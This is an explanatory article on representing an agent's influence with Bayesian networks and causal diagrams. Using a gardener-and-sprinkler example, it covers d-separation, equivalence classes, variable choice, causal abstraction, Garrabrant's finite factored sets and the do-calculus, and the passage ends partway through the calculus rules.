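# Representing an agent's influence over the world with Bayesian networks and causal diagrams

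## What a causal diagram says about an agent and its surroundings

A causal diagram uses points to represent features of a situation, and an arrow from A to B means that A acts directly on B. A Bayesian network has the same structure, plus a table for each feature that gives the probability of each of its values for every combination of values of the features that point to it. People in statistics, epidemiology, econometrics and computer science use such models to work out what a treatment or policy would change. The models can also describe an agent, meaning anything that chooses between options, such as a person, a firm or a program. The agent's choice is another point in the diagram, and the arrows leading away from it show which features the choice can affect.

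A gardener can wet a lawn but obviously cannot stop the rain. Yet a record of the gardener's days may show that it rains much less often when the sprinkler is on, and the record alone doesn't rule out that the sprinkler prevents rain. A formal account of what an agent can affect has to let us derive the right answer from stated assumptions, by steps that another person can check, and it has to work even where intuition fails.

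Decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose, is one field that needs an account of an agent's influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) describes a woman whose potassium deficiency makes her likely both to eat bananas and to suffer migraines. Her banana eating is correlated with her migraines, but giving up bananas would not prevent them. On the common view, she should keep eating bananas, and a theory of choice needs some way to yield that answer.

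In the third post of the series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues treat agency as goal-directedness and list eight dimensions along which a system can have more or less of it. One dimension is influence. A language model that only its developers use has less influence than one that serves millions of people. They hope that a better understanding of agency will help researchers judge whether a system is dangerously agentic, design systems that are not agents, and preserve human agency. This is still a research programme rather than a set of results, but the causal tools it relies on are older and much better established.

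The history of causal diagrams begins in the 1920s with Sewall Wright, an American biologist and statistician. In 1985 Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, coined the term "Bayesian network" for models that artificial intelligence researchers were then using for prediction and diagnosis. Two books have since shaped the field. Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines developed methods for inferring causal structure from statistical data in a book first published in 1993. Pearl's *Causality* (2000, second edition 2009) gave rules for computing the effects of interventions and for evaluating the truth of claims about what would have happened otherwise.

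### The gardener's network

The running example is a gardener with a lawn and a sprinkler. Four random variables describe each day. A random variable is a quantity with several possible values and a probability for each.

| Variable | Arrows from | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud, C | none | cloudy 0.5, clear 0.5 |
| Rain, R | C | rain 0.8 if cloudy, 0.2 if clear |
| Sprinkler, S | C | on 0.1 if cloudy, 0.5 if clear |
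| Grass, G | R and S | wet 1 if it rains; 0.9 if it does not rain and the sprinkler is on; 0 if neither |

Each entry is a conditional probability. P(A | B), the probability of A given B, is the probability that A and B both hold divided by the probability that B holds. The row for S describes the gardener's habit of looking at the sky and, more often than not, leaving the sprinkler off when it is cloudy. The grass is wet if it rains, or if the sprinkler is on and its valve works. The 0.9 in the last row is the probability that the valve works.

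The graph is shaped like a diamond. C is at the top, with arrows to R and S, and R and S each have an arrow to G at the bottom. It is a directed acyclic graph because every line has an arrowhead and no path along the arrows returns to its starting point. R and S are called the parents of G because they have arrows into it.

The tables together define a joint distribution, a probability for every possible day. The rules of probability alone always allow one to write

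P(C, R, S, G) = P(C) · P(R | C) · P(S | C, R) · P(G | C, R, S).

The graph allows something shorter, because each variable needs only its parents:

P(C, R, S, G) = P(C) · P(R | C) · P(S | C) · P(G | R, S).

A cloudy day with rain, the sprinkler off and wet grass has probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.36. Adding up such products gives a probability of 0.3 that the sprinkler is on, 0.5 that it rains, and 0.689 that the grass is wet. For any number of variables, the joint probability is the product, over all variables, of P(variable | its parents). The factorised version needs 9 numbers for these four two-valued variables, compared with 15 for a full table. The saving grows fast because each new variable roughly doubles the size of the full table.

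### Reading independence off the arrows

The shorter product is valid only if the omitted variables make no difference. This assumption is called the Markov condition. It states that, given its parents, each variable is independent of every other variable that can't be reached from it by following the arrows. In the garden, someone who knows the state of the sky learns nothing more about rain from the state of the sprinkler.

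Pearl (2009), in *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models*, derives the Markov condition as a theorem. The condition follows if each variable's value is determined by its parents and its own background disturbance, and if these disturbances are independent of one another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines treat the condition more as an empirical assumption about well-chosen variables at the human scale, and defend it partly by pointing out that randomised trials already presuppose a special case of it. The encyclopedia also lists cases where the condition fails, namely entangled particles in quantum physics, variables whose definitions overlap, and variables that are too coarse. The garden model could easily have a variable that is too coarse. If the gardener responds to how dark the clouds are, but the model records only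 "cloudy" or "clear", then the sprinkler gives information about rain beyond what the cloud variable provides. Nancy Cartwright has argued that the condition can also fail for genuinely random processes, and Daniel Hausman and James Woodward have defended it for such processes.

The Markov condition has many consequences that are tedious to derive one at a time. A graphical test called d-separation (the d stands for "directional") gives them directly. A path between two variables is any route along the lines of the graph, with or against the arrows. Whether a set Z of known variables blocks a path depends on the three shapes that can occur along it:

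- In a chain, A → M → B, knowing M blocks the path.
- In a fork, A ← M → B, knowing M blocks the path too.
- In a collider, A → M ← B, the path is blocked to begin with, and knowing M, or anything that M leads to, opens it.

Z d-separates two variables if it blocks every path between them.

The garden contains all of these. The fork R ← C → S explains why, in the gardener's record, rain has probability 0.3 when the sprinkler is on and about 0.59 when it is off. The difference disappears among days with the same sky. On clear days, for example, the probability of rain is 0.2 whether the sprinkler is on or off.

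Although C → R → G is a chain, knowing R does not make the sky and the grass independent, because a path through S stays open. On rainless days the grass is wet with probability 0.45 under a clear sky and 0.09 under a cloudy one, because the gardener waters more when it is clear. The sky and the grass become independent only once both R and S are known.

People find the collider R → G ← S strange because rain and the sprinkler, which are independent on clear days, become dependent once their shared effect is known. On a clear day, the probability of rain is 0.2. If a neighbour notices that the grass is wet, it rises to about 0.36. If she then sees that the sprinkler is off, rain is certain, since nothing else in the model wets the grass. If she sees that it is on, the probability falls to about 0.22. Pearl gives the example of a graduate school that admits students for either high grades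 or musical talent. Among its students the two will be negatively correlated, even if they are unrelated in the general population.

If Z d-separates two variables, they are independent given Z in every distribution that fits the graph. Without d-separation, they are dependent given Z in almost all such distributions, since independence would require the probabilities along the open paths to balance exactly. The assumption that no such balance occurs is called faithfulness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it as a rule of method, not a law, under which one should prefer a graph that implies the observed independence to one that is merely consistent with it.

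### Why the data do not settle the arrows

So far nothing has required the arrows to mean causes. They encode independence, and different arrows can encode the same independence.

Suppose we reverse the arrow between the sky and the sprinkler. The new graph has S → C → R, and R and S still point to G. We can calculate its probability tables from the old ones. The sprinkler is on with probability 0.3, and the sky is cloudy with probability 1/6 when the sprinkler is on and about 0.64 when it is off. Each possible day has the same probability in both networks, so any record of the garden, however long, would fit both equally well. But anyone who read the new arrows as causes would conclude that turning on the sprinkler makes clouds less likely and cuts the probability of rain from 0.5 to 0.3.

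In *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, Verma and Pearl (1990) gave a graphical criterion for this kind of equivalence. Two graphs encode the same independences exactly when they have the same skeleton (the lines without their arrowheads) and the same v-structures (colliders whose two parents have no line between them). Morten Frydenberg proved the same result independently, and *Algebraic implicitization techniques in the graphical models program* (2026) restates it in terms of statistical models, as the condition for two graphs to allow the same set of distributions. The garden has one v-structure, R → G ← S. Reversing C → S preserves it and creates no other. Reversing both arrows out of C would make C a collider, and the new graph would not be equivalent to the original because it would make rain and sprinkler independent.

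A graph outside the equivalence class can also fit a given distribution, but it needs more parameters. Suppose someone builds the garden's network in the order grass, rain, sprinkler, sky, and draws only the arrows needed to fit the probabilities. The resulting network yields the same probabilities as the original, but it has five arrows instead of four and 11 table entries instead of 9. *Bayesian Networks Aren't Necessarily Causal*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, works through a similar case with data on rain, a sprinkler and a slippery pavement, and one reader objected there that the wrong-looking network needs more parameters. That is a fair point, but counting parameters doesn't rule out every such network, because the one in which the sprinkler governs the sky needs no more than the original.

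The causal reading of a Bayesian network adds the claim that each table describes a mechanism, and that one mechanism can change while the others stay the same. Suppose the gardener fits a perfect valve. In the original network, he has to rewrite only the table for G. In the network that starts from the grass, he has to rewrite three of the four tables, even though the sky, the rain and his own habits have not changed. Pearl makes the same observation about a rule of switching the sprinkler off when it rains, which the causal network can represent with a new arrow from rain to sprinkler and a change to one table.

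The LessWrong commenter who raised the objection about parameters also made a good practical case for causal models. Scientists apply one model to many instances, and the comment gives the example of days when the sprinkler happens to be switched off or somebody has put up a tarpaulin. A causal model is useful because each of these days is a small local change to the same network, and no agent outside the world has to make that change.

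Observation alone doesn't determine which way the arrows point, so we need other evidence, such as time order or an experiment. If the clouds gather before the gardener turns on the sprinkler, the sprinkler did not cause them. The gardener could also toss a coin each morning to decide whether to water, so that the sky no longer affects the sprinkler. If rain then fell equally often on watered and unwatered days, that would refute the graph with S → C.

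### Upstream, downstream and three kinds of question

The arrows in a causal diagram show which variables can influence an agent's action and which the action can influence. X is upstream of Y, and Y is downstream of X, if a directed path leads from X to Y. In the gardener's diagram, C is upstream of S because the sky affects whether he waters, and G is downstream of S. R is neither upstream nor downstream of S, because no directed path joins them, although they share a cause, C, and an effect, G.

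An agent that acts at S can change only what lies downstream of S. When the gardener sets the sprinkler by choice rather than from habit, the sky no longer affects it, so we remove the arrow from C to S (the full procedure, the do-operator, comes later). S now has no parents, so every path from S begins with an arrow pointing away from it. If the rest of the arrows point the same way, the path ends downstream of S. Otherwise, the path contains a collider, which blocks it. The only path from the sprinkler to the rain is now S → G ← R, which is blocked by the collider G. The choice and the rain are therefore independent, and the probability of rain stays at 0.5.

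A choice can affect only variables downstream of it, but it may not affect all of them. If the valve never worked, the gardener's choice would change nothing despite the arrow from S to G, and a careful modeller would delete that arrow. Cancellation is harder to spot. Suppose a neighbour waters the lawn whenever she sees the sprinkler off, and her hose wets the grass exactly as reliably as the sprinkler does. The sprinkler then affects the grass both directly and through the neighbour, and the two effects cancel. Such an exact match would be a coincidence in most natural systems, but less of one where somebody is deliberately compensating for what the agent does.

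Claims about what is downstream are also more stable than claims about correlation, because they describe the world and do not depend on what the observer knows. In Pearl's garden example, the claim that the sprinkler is independent of the rain is false at first, becomes true when the observer learns the state of the sky, and becomes false again when the observer also sees the wet grass. The claim that turning the sprinkler on would not affect the rain stays true throughout.

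The questions we can use a model to answer differ in the same way. *A Review of the Role of Causality in Developing Trustworthy AI Systems* (2023) credits Pearl and Mackenzie with the image of a ladder whose rungs are seeing, doing and imagining. Here are the three rungs in the garden example.

- Seeing: the sprinkler is on this morning, so how likely is it that the grass is wet? The joint distribution suffices, and the answer is 0.93.
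- Doing: if the gardener turned the sprinkler on today whatever the sky looked like, how likely would wet grass be? This requires the causal arrows.
- Imagining: the sprinkler was on and the grass is wet, so would it have been wet had the sprinkler been off? This requires a still more detailed model, a structural causal model, in which a separate background variable accounts for each element of chance.

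Seeing a sprinkler running and turning it on support different conclusions, because a sprinkler found running is also evidence of a clear sky. *Probabilistic Causal Models*, a textbook chapter, draws the same contrast with the seasons, since finding the sprinkler on is a sign of the dry season and turning it on is not. Pearl's *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) ranks causal questions by level, and a question can be answered only with information from its own level or a higher one. No amount of observation can therefore answer a question about doing unless somebody also supplies causal assumptions. This is the central limitation for an agent, because it deliberates mostly about what to do, while its experience consists largely of observations.

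### Influence, control and power

An agent influences X if some change in its choice would change the probability distribution of X. The gardener influences the grass but not the rain. Influence in this sense is either present or absent, and even a tiny effect counts, so a single voter influences the result of a national election.

An agent's control over a variable is the degree to which the agent's choices determine its value. The voter has almost no control. The gardener has a fair amount of control over whether the grass is wet, but rain wets it whatever he does, and a stuck valve may prevent him from watering it on a dry day. There are several competing ways to quantify control.

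Power is the ability to bring about outcomes across a range of goals the agent might have. If the gardener wants a wet lawn, he can turn on the sprinkler. If he wants a dry lawn, he can leave the sprinkler off, but rain may still wet it. If he wants rain to fill the reservoir, he can do nothing to bring it about. A tarpaulin on a roller would add to his power because it would serve some goals that the sprinkler does not. An agent can have complete control over one variable and still have little power. For example, a prisoner who fully controls the light switch in the cell can satisfy very few of the wishes a prisoner might have.

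The literature does not use the words "influence", "control" and "power" consistently, so readers comparing papers have to check the formulas. In *Graphical Models for Probabilistic and Causal Reasoning*, Pearl calls every link in a network an influence, with its strength expressed by the conditional probabilities. In his 2009 chapter, which is closer to the usage here, he tests for causal influence by checking whether the distribution of one variable is sensitive to the value at which somebody sets another. He also uses "control" there for the act of setting a variable from outside, as in price control, and not for the degree to which an agent succeeds in determining something. MacDermott and colleagues use "influence" for several measures that other writers would call control or power, including causal channel capacity (how much information an agent's actions can carry to what comes after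 them) and power in Markov decision processes, a standard model of choice over time.

Influence, control and power are also relative to the variables in the diagram. MacDermott and colleagues use the example of a gardener, Mr Jones. They remark that if his sprinkler broke, he would have no agency within a model that contains only the sprinkler and the grass, though he might still be able to walk around his garden.

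## Choosing the variables and the arrows

What an agent can influence depends on which variables are in the diagram, so somebody has to choose them before any calculation starts. The choice takes judgement, but there is a procedure for it:

1. List the variables. They should include whatever the agent chooses and whatever the question is about.
2. Fix the possible values of each variable, so that exactly one of them holds in every case. "Off", "on for part of the day" and "on all day" would do for a sprinkler. "On" and "on before noon" would not, because they overlap.
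3. Decide what to leave in the background.
4. Test each possible arrow. To decide whether X → Y belongs, imagine holding every other variable in the diagram fixed and changing only X. Draw the arrow if this would change the probabilities of Y for at least one setting of the other variables.

In the gardener's diagram, the arrow from the sprinkler to the grass passes the test because turning the sprinkler on raises the probability of wet grass from 0 to 0.9 on a day without rain. The sprinkler makes no difference on rainy days, but the test requires a difference in only one setting of the other variables. An arrow from the sky to the grass fails because changing the sky does not affect the grass if the rain and the sprinkler stay the same.

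Which arrows a diagram needs depends on which variables it includes. Suppose we leave out rain. With the sprinkler off, a change from a clear sky to a cloudy one now raises the probability of wet grass from 0.2 to 0.8, so the sky needs an arrow to the grass. Neither this diagram nor the one with rain is wrong, so Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, let an arrow stand for direct causation relative to a given set of variables.

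Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) prove in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* that one can safely drop a variable that affects nothing else in the diagram. They prove the same for a variable that nobody is going to set, provided the diagram has no loops. The sprinkler's valve stays in the background because nobody is going to set it, and it appears only as the 0.9 in the table for the grass. If the gardener starts to tinker with the valve, it needs its own variable in the diagram.

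### Mistakes and their symptoms

Dropping a variable that affects two others can break the Markov condition, because the background disturbances of those two become dependent. If the gardener drops the sky, rain and the sprinkler are still correlated, but nothing in the diagram accounts for it. Drawing an arrow between them would be wrong in either direction, because setting one by experiment doesn't change the other. A correlation that appears in the records but disappears in such experiments is a sign of an omitted common cause.

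Spirtes, in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, states the Markov condition only for sets of variables with no hidden common causes. The restriction matters because, as Spirtes and Scheines point out, if two variables have a linear relationship and may share a hidden cause, any observed correlation is compatible with any size of effect, including none.

If the gardener waters whenever the grass is dry, the grass and the sprinkler affect each other. Both arrows pass the test, so the diagram contains a loop, and the product of the tables no longer defines a joint distribution. Giving each variable a time removes the loop: grass in the morning → sprinkler at noon → grass in the evening.

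A loop can still be legitimate shorthand for a process that settles down. Say that soil moisture each hour is 2 plus half the water flow of the hour before, and that an automatic valve sets the flow to 6 minus half the moisture of the hour before. Both settle at 4. Rubenstein and colleagues show that, for linear processes like this one, the settled values obey equations with a loop in them:

moisture = 2 + flow/2, and flow = 6 − moisture/2.

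These equations correctly predict what happens if somebody holds a variable at one value permanently. For example, if the flow is held at 8, moisture settles at 6. The equations don't cover what happens if somebody opens the valve to 8 for one hour and then lets go. Only the version with times in it can show that moisture jumps to 6 and then returns to about 4.

Some variables are related by definition rather than by cause. The gardener might add a variable for the number of water sources that day, which is rain plus sprinkler. It correlates strongly with both, but rain doesn't cause the number to go up the way it causes the grass to be wet. Some combinations of settings are therefore impossible, such as no rain, no sprinkler and two sources. *Causal Models with Constraints* (Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock, 2023) gives the example of total cholesterol, defined as the sum of LDL and HDL. A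 standard causal model cannot contain all three variables, because it would allow somebody to set all three at once. The paper extends the models with explicit constraints. In simple cases it is easier to leave the defined variable out and calculate it afterwards.

Leaving out LDL and HDL and keeping only total cholesterol is worse. In Spirtes and Scheines's hypothetical example, LDL causes heart disease and HDL prevents it. They also consider a version in which only total cholesterol matters. The table gives the probability of heart disease in both versions.

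| HDL | LDL | Total | If the two kinds have opposite effects | If only the total matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| high | low | medium | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| low | high | medium | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| high | high | high | 0.3 | 0.8 |

If HDL and LDL have opposite effects on heart disease, "set total cholesterol to medium" has no single meaning. Doing it by raising HDL brings the probability of heart disease to 0.1, and doing it by raising LDL brings it to 0.8. Spirtes and Scheines call such a manipulation ambiguous. A single randomised trial would not reveal the ambiguity, because it would return one number with no sign that the number depended on the choice of drug. The ambiguity becomes apparent only when several experiments set the variable to the same value and get different results. According to Rubenstein and colleagues, this happened in studies of diets, some of which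 found that higher total cholesterol increased heart disease while others found that it reduced it. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) works through a related example and argues that perhaps no causal graph over total cholesterol and heart disease is adequate, whichever way the arrow points.

If heart disease depends only on the total, setting the total to medium gives a 0.3 probability of heart disease however one does it, so the coarse variable is safe for questions about that disease. In the same example, HDL also causes another disease, with probability 0.9 when HDL is high and 0.2 when it is low, and the probability of that disease still depends on how one sets the total. The safe case also requires two probabilities to be exactly equal. The faithfulness assumption rules out such coincidences, so Spirtes and Scheines have to relax it.

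### When a coarse model agrees with a fine one

Every diagram is coarse in some respect. "Rain" covers both drizzle and downpours. What we need to know is when a coarse model still gives the right answers about interventions, and Rubenstein and colleagues answer this with a definition of an exact transformation. It involves a fine model with variables X, a coarse model with variables Y, and two rules. The rule τ converts each fine state into a coarse one, as adding LDL to HDL does. The rule ω matches each allowed intervention on the fine model with an intervention on the coarse model. The transformation is exact if, for every allowed intervention i,

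distribution of τ(X) under do(i) = distribution of Y under do(ω(i)),

where do(i) means that somebody carries out intervention i. We can intervene in the fine model and then summarise, or summarise first and intervene in the coarse model, and the probabilities come out the same. *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024) puts this as the requirement that interventions and transformations commute.

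The rule ω has to meet two more conditions. Every intervention on the coarse model must correspond to at least one on the fine model, so that the coarse model includes only settings that someone could bring about. ω must also preserve the order of interventions. If setting more variables turns intervention i into intervention j, without undoing any of i's settings, the same must hold for their coarse counterparts. Without this condition, doing nothing in the fine model could count as an intervention in the coarse one. Rubenstein and colleagues give an example in which two quantities always cancel, so their untouched sum looks exactly like a sum that someone has set to zero.

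A causal diagram can sometimes replace several variables with their average and still predict the average effect exactly. Suppose two hoses water two flower beds. Each unit of opening on hose A gives the left bed 3 litres and the right bed 1, while each unit on hose B gives each bed 2. Both hoses deliver 4 litres per unit in total, so the average water per bed depends only on the average opening. Opening both hoses to 2 gives an average of 8 litres per bed, and so does opening A to 1 and B to 3. Rubenstein and colleagues prove a general version of this for linear models in which every cause has the same total effect. If hose B leaked, the average opening would be ambiguous in the same way as total cholesterol, because the same average could give different amounts of water.

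Exactness also depends on which interventions we allow. The hose example works if the gardener always sets both hoses. If he could set hose A and leave hose B to vary as usual, the average opening would have no fixed value, and no intervention on the coarse model would match what he did. A further worry is that the modeller chooses τ and ω separately. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, propose stricter definitions, in which τ determines which interventions on the two models correspond.

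A claim of influence can therefore change with how finely the model divides its variables. Suppose a clinic raises its patients' total cholesterol from low to medium, in a population where HDL and LDL have opposite effects on heart disease. It raises HDL in four patients out of seven and LDL in the other three. The overall probability of heart disease stays at 0.4, so the clinic has no influence on heart disease in a model that contains only total cholesterol. But the clinic could lower the probability to 0.1 by raising only HDL, or increase it to 0.8 by raising only LDL. Combining variables can also make influence appear. The gardener influences "water reaching the lawn", which combines rain with the sprinkler, even though he doesn't influence the rain.

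### Garrabrant's objection

Methods for learning causal diagrams from data generally start after somebody has chosen the variables. *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents* (Zheng, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes an online platform where AI agents help with the work around the learning algorithms, but choosing the variables is still one of the user's decisions. Excluding or recoding a variable can change the resulting graph. In the paper's example, the algorithm finds hidden variables behind the answers to 50 items from a personality questionnaire, but a hidden variable may correspond to a known trait, mix several groups of questions, or merely capture people's style of responding.

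In 2021 Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made this into an objection to Pearl's approach. He argued that Pearl's method for inferring causal order relies on both statistical data and the division of the world into variables, which the user supplies. The user can't easily avoid this choice by including every variable that could be defined on the possible states of the world, because many of those variables are functions of one another, and Pearl's method handles such variables badly.

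In the garden example, suppose the modeller records the sky twice, once as clear, grey or black and once as clear or cloudy, and the gardener responds only to the coarser distinction. Once we know whether it is cloudy, learning the exact shade gives no further information about the sprinkler. Learning whether it is cloudy also adds nothing if we already know the shade, because the shade determines it. Yet the sky and the sprinkler are dependent. No graph can represent all of this by d-separation, because in any graph where each description of the sky separates the other from the sprinkler, the sprinkler is independent of both descriptions together. Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024), in *Factored space models*, make this argument using a list of numbers and their average.

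Garrabrant is mainly interested in agents, which often act on coarse descriptions of things that haven't happened yet. In the podcast interview *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021), Filan gives the example of a chess player whose guess about the opponent's reply affects their move, which then affects the reply. Garrabrant suspects that many such loops come from treating a variable and a coarse copy of it as a single variable.

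### Finite factored sets

Garrabrant's alternative starts with a finite set of possible states and no chosen variables. Any question that sorts the states into groups counts as a variable. For the states 0, 1, 2 and 3, "is it even?" is a variable, and so is "is it less than 2?" The framework then needs four definitions:

- A *factorisation* is a set of questions such that every combination of answers picks out exactly one state. "Is it even?" and "is it less than 2?" form a factorisation of the four numbers. Each question in it is a factor, and Garrabrant treats the factors as independent sources of randomness.
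- The *history* of a variable is the smallest set of factors that one needs to know in order to work out its value.
- Two variables are *orthogonal* if their histories have no factor in common.
- X is *before* Y if the history of Y includes the whole history of X. It is strictly before Y if the history of Y also includes something more.

Garrabrant and colleagues show how to turn a Bayesian network into this form, with one factor for each variable and each combination of its parents' values. In the garden, the sky gets one factor. Rain gets two, one for whether it would rain under a clear sky and one for whether it would rain under a cloudy sky. The sprinkler also gets two, and the grass gets four. This makes nine factors, one for each number in the tables. The history of the sky contains one factor, the histories of rain and the sprinkler contain three each, and the history of the grass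 contains all nine. The sky therefore comes before rain and the sprinkler, and all three come before the grass. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that this order always agrees with the directed paths for the variables in the original network.

Rain and the sprinkler are not orthogonal, because both histories include the factor for the sky. On clear days, rain depends only on rain's clear-sky factor and the sprinkler only on the sprinkler's clear-sky factor, so they are orthogonal given the sky. (The full definition of a conditional history also requires that the known fact not tie factors inside the history to factors outside it.) By the central theorem, two variables are orthogonal given a third exactly when they are independent given the third in every distribution that keeps the factors independent. Orthogonality therefore serves the same purpose as d-separation, and it also works for variables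 that are functions of one another.

This lets Garrabrant order some pairs of variables that Pearl's method cannot. Let X and Y be two dependent variables with values 0 and 1, and let "X xor Y" be 1 if they differ and 0 if they agree. Suppose X is independent of X xor Y. For example, X could be whether the grass is wet, and Y the reading of a moisture sensor that is wrong on 10% of days, whether the grass is wet or dry. Then X xor Y is whether the sensor is wrong.

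Pearl's method finds that X and Y are dependent but cannot determine the causal structure, since X → Y, Y → X and a common cause would all fit. Garrabrant takes the independence of X and Z = X xor Y as evidence that X and Z are orthogonal. In the argument below, H(X) is the history of X.

1. X and Z are orthogonal, so H(X) and H(Z) have no factor in common.
2. Z varies, so H(Z) is not empty.
3. Y and Z together determine X, so every factor in H(X) is in H(Y) or H(Z). By step 1 it is not in H(Z), so all of H(X) lies within H(Y), and X is before Y.
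4. Suppose H(X) and H(Y) were equal. X and Y together determine Z, so H(Z) would lie within H(X). That contradicts steps 1 and 2. X is therefore strictly before Y.

The wetness of the grass correctly comes before the sensor's reading. The argument doesn't work in reverse, because the error depends on the reading. The sensor is wrong on about 5% of the days when it reads "wet" and about 20% of the days when it reads "dry".

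The result is less unusual than it seems when compared only with Pearl's work. Zheng and colleagues describe other methods that find an arrow's direction from assumptions about the noise, and Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge earlier work that uses the independence of functions of two binary variables.

### Replies, and what the method does not supply

In the online discussion of Garrabrant's talk, one reader pointed out that his condition holds for any two variables that each have probability one half. For example, it holds for whether a person is above the median height and whether the same person is above the median age, but it makes no sense to say that height comes before age. The gardener could run into the same problem with a rain gauge that is wrong on 10% of days. It rains on exactly half of all days, so the gauge's error is independent of both the rain and the gauge's reading.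 By steps 1 to 4, the rain and the reading would each come strictly before the other.

Garrabrant answers that the method applies only when there is no such coincidence. If the probability of rain were 0.51, the reading would no longer be independent of the error. Pearl's faithfulness assumption excludes coincidences too, but probabilities of one half are common wherever there is symmetry or someone has no reason to favour either answer. Garrabrant conceded to Filan that this is a limitation and sketched an extension that would allow for symmetries, but he had not worked it out.

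Another reader questioned whether the order has much to do with causation. Suppose Alice knows the contents of three envelopes, and Bob knows the contents of ten, including Alice's three. They may have looked separately, Alice may have told Bob about her three, or Bob may have told Alice. In all of these cases, Alice's knowledge is strictly before Bob's because it depends on fewer basic facts. But if Bob told Alice, his knowledge affects hers, and a causal diagram would have an arrow from Bob to Alice. This is a serious objection for questions about influence. Garrabrant told Filan that his deepest disagreement with Pearl is over whether variables have any reality beyond the information they contain. On his view, if two variables have the same content, there is no further fact about which of them another variable responds to.

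The theory covers only finite sets, and the central theorem fails in some infinite cases. Inferring order from data requires many repeated trials, as it does in Pearl's framework. The number of candidate variables is also enormous, because every way of grouping the joint states counts as a variable, and ten two-valued variables already have 1,024 joint states.

For an agent deciding what to do, the framework's largest gap is that it has no ready account of interventions. Garrabrant and colleagues define history, independence and time, but their main text has no counterpart to setting a variable. Garrabrant did suggest to Filan that a factored set contains the beginnings of one, since we can imagine changing one factor and leaving the others alone. This works for factors, but most variables of interest are not factors. In the moisture sensor example, suppose the only factors are the state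 of the grass and whether the sensor is wrong. If the grass is dry and the sensor is right, we could change the reading to "wet" by wetting the grass or by making the sensor err, and the factored set doesn't determine which of these counts as setting the reading. In a causal diagram with an arrow from the grass to the sensor, setting the reading leaves the grass dry.

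## Computing what an agent's action would change

Conditioning gives the probabilities that follow from finding the sprinkler on. The do-operator gives those that follow from turning it on.

To compute the effect of do(X = x), delete every arrow into X, fix X at x, and leave all the other tables alone. The joint distribution then loses one factor, the table for X. The result is the truncated factorisation:

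When an agent sets X to x, the joint probability of the other variables, written P(other variables | do(X = x)), is the product of P(variable | its parents) over every variable except X, with X = x wherever X is a parent.

If the gardener turns the sprinkler on whatever the sky looks like, this becomes

P(C, R, G | do(S = 1)) = P(C) · P(R | C) · P(G | R, S = 1).

The missing factor is P(S | C), which describes the gardener's habit. With the sprinkler turned on, the probability of wet grass is 0.4 from cloudy days with rain, 0.09 from cloudy days without rain, 0.1 from clear days with rain and 0.36 from clear days without rain, so P(G = 1 | do(S = 1)) = 0.95. With the sprinkler turned off, only rain wets the grass, so P(G = 1 | do(S = 0)) = 0.50. The effect of the sprinkler is the difference, 0.45.

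An equivalent form of the formula divides the ordinary joint probability by P(x | parents of X). In the gardener's record, a cloudy, rainy day with the sprinkler on and the grass wet has probability 0.04. He turns the sprinkler on only one cloudy day in ten, so we divide by 0.1 and get 0.4, as above.

Pearl's *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions* (1994) describes an action as a switch, a new variable F with a single arrow into S. When F is "idle", the gardener follows his habit, and when F is "on" or "off", it overrides the habit. Conditioning on F = on in the expanded diagram gives the same result as do(S = 1) in the original. Any variable could have a switch like this, so a causal diagram can be used to predict the effects of actions that nobody had in mind when drawing it. Engineers likewise use a circuit diagram to work out the effect of adding a voltage source that the diagram doesn't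 show.

### Why the record understates the effect

In the gardener's record, the grass is wet on 93% of the days when the sprinkler is on and about 58.6% of the days when it is off. This gap of about 0.344 is smaller than the true effect of 0.45 because the gardener mostly leaves the sprinkler off when it is cloudy, and rain is then likely to wet the grass anyway.

The cure is to compare days with the same sky.

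| Sky | Share of all days | Wet if sprinkler on | Wet if sprinkler off | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.20 | 0.72 |
| Cloudy | 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.18 |

Averaging each column over all days gives 0.95 and 0.50, the same values as the truncated factorisation. Averages taken from the raw record weight the same figures wrongly, because clear days make up about 83% of the days with the sprinkler on but only about 36% of the days with it off.

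This method is called back-door adjustment, because the misleading association travels along paths that enter X through an arrow pointing into it. In the garden, the only such path is S ← C → R → G. To find the effect of X on Y, choose a set of variables Z that contains nothing downstream of X and blocks every back-door path from X to Y. Then

P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) · P(z), summed over the values of Z.

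Adjusting for rain also blocks the back-door path, so a gardener who records the rain doesn't need to record the sky. His calculation for the sprinkler being on would be 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95. He shouldn't adjust for the dampness of the soil under the grass, because the sprinkler affects it. Comparing only days with equally damp soil would remove some of the effect he is trying to measure.

If he recorded neither sky nor rain, he could not calculate the effect, because his figures of 0.93 and 0.586 would fit both this garden, where the effect is 0.45, and a garden with no common cause, where it is 0.344. In *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, Pearl (2012) calls a causal quantity identifiable if any two models that satisfy the stated assumptions and give the same observed probabilities also give the same value for that quantity.

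### The three rules of the do-calculus

Back-door adjustment needs a suitable set of recorded variables, and sometimes there isn't one. The do-calculus is more general. It has three rules for rewriting an expression that contains do, and each rule applies only if a d-separation test passes in a diagram with some arrows deleted. In the rules below, X, Y, Z and W are disjoint sets of variables, and X and W may be empty.

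- **Rule 1 lets one add or drop an observation.** P(y | do(x), z, w) = P(y | do(x), w) if X and W d-separate Y from Z once the arrows into X are gone. If the gardener has set the sprinkler and knows whether it rained, the sky tells him nothing more about the grass.
- **Rule 2 lets one exchange an action for an observation.** P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), z, w) if X and W d-separate Y from Z once the arrows into X and the arrows out of Z are gone. On clear days, the grass is wet with probability 0.92 whether the gardener sets the sprinkler to "on" or merely finds it on.
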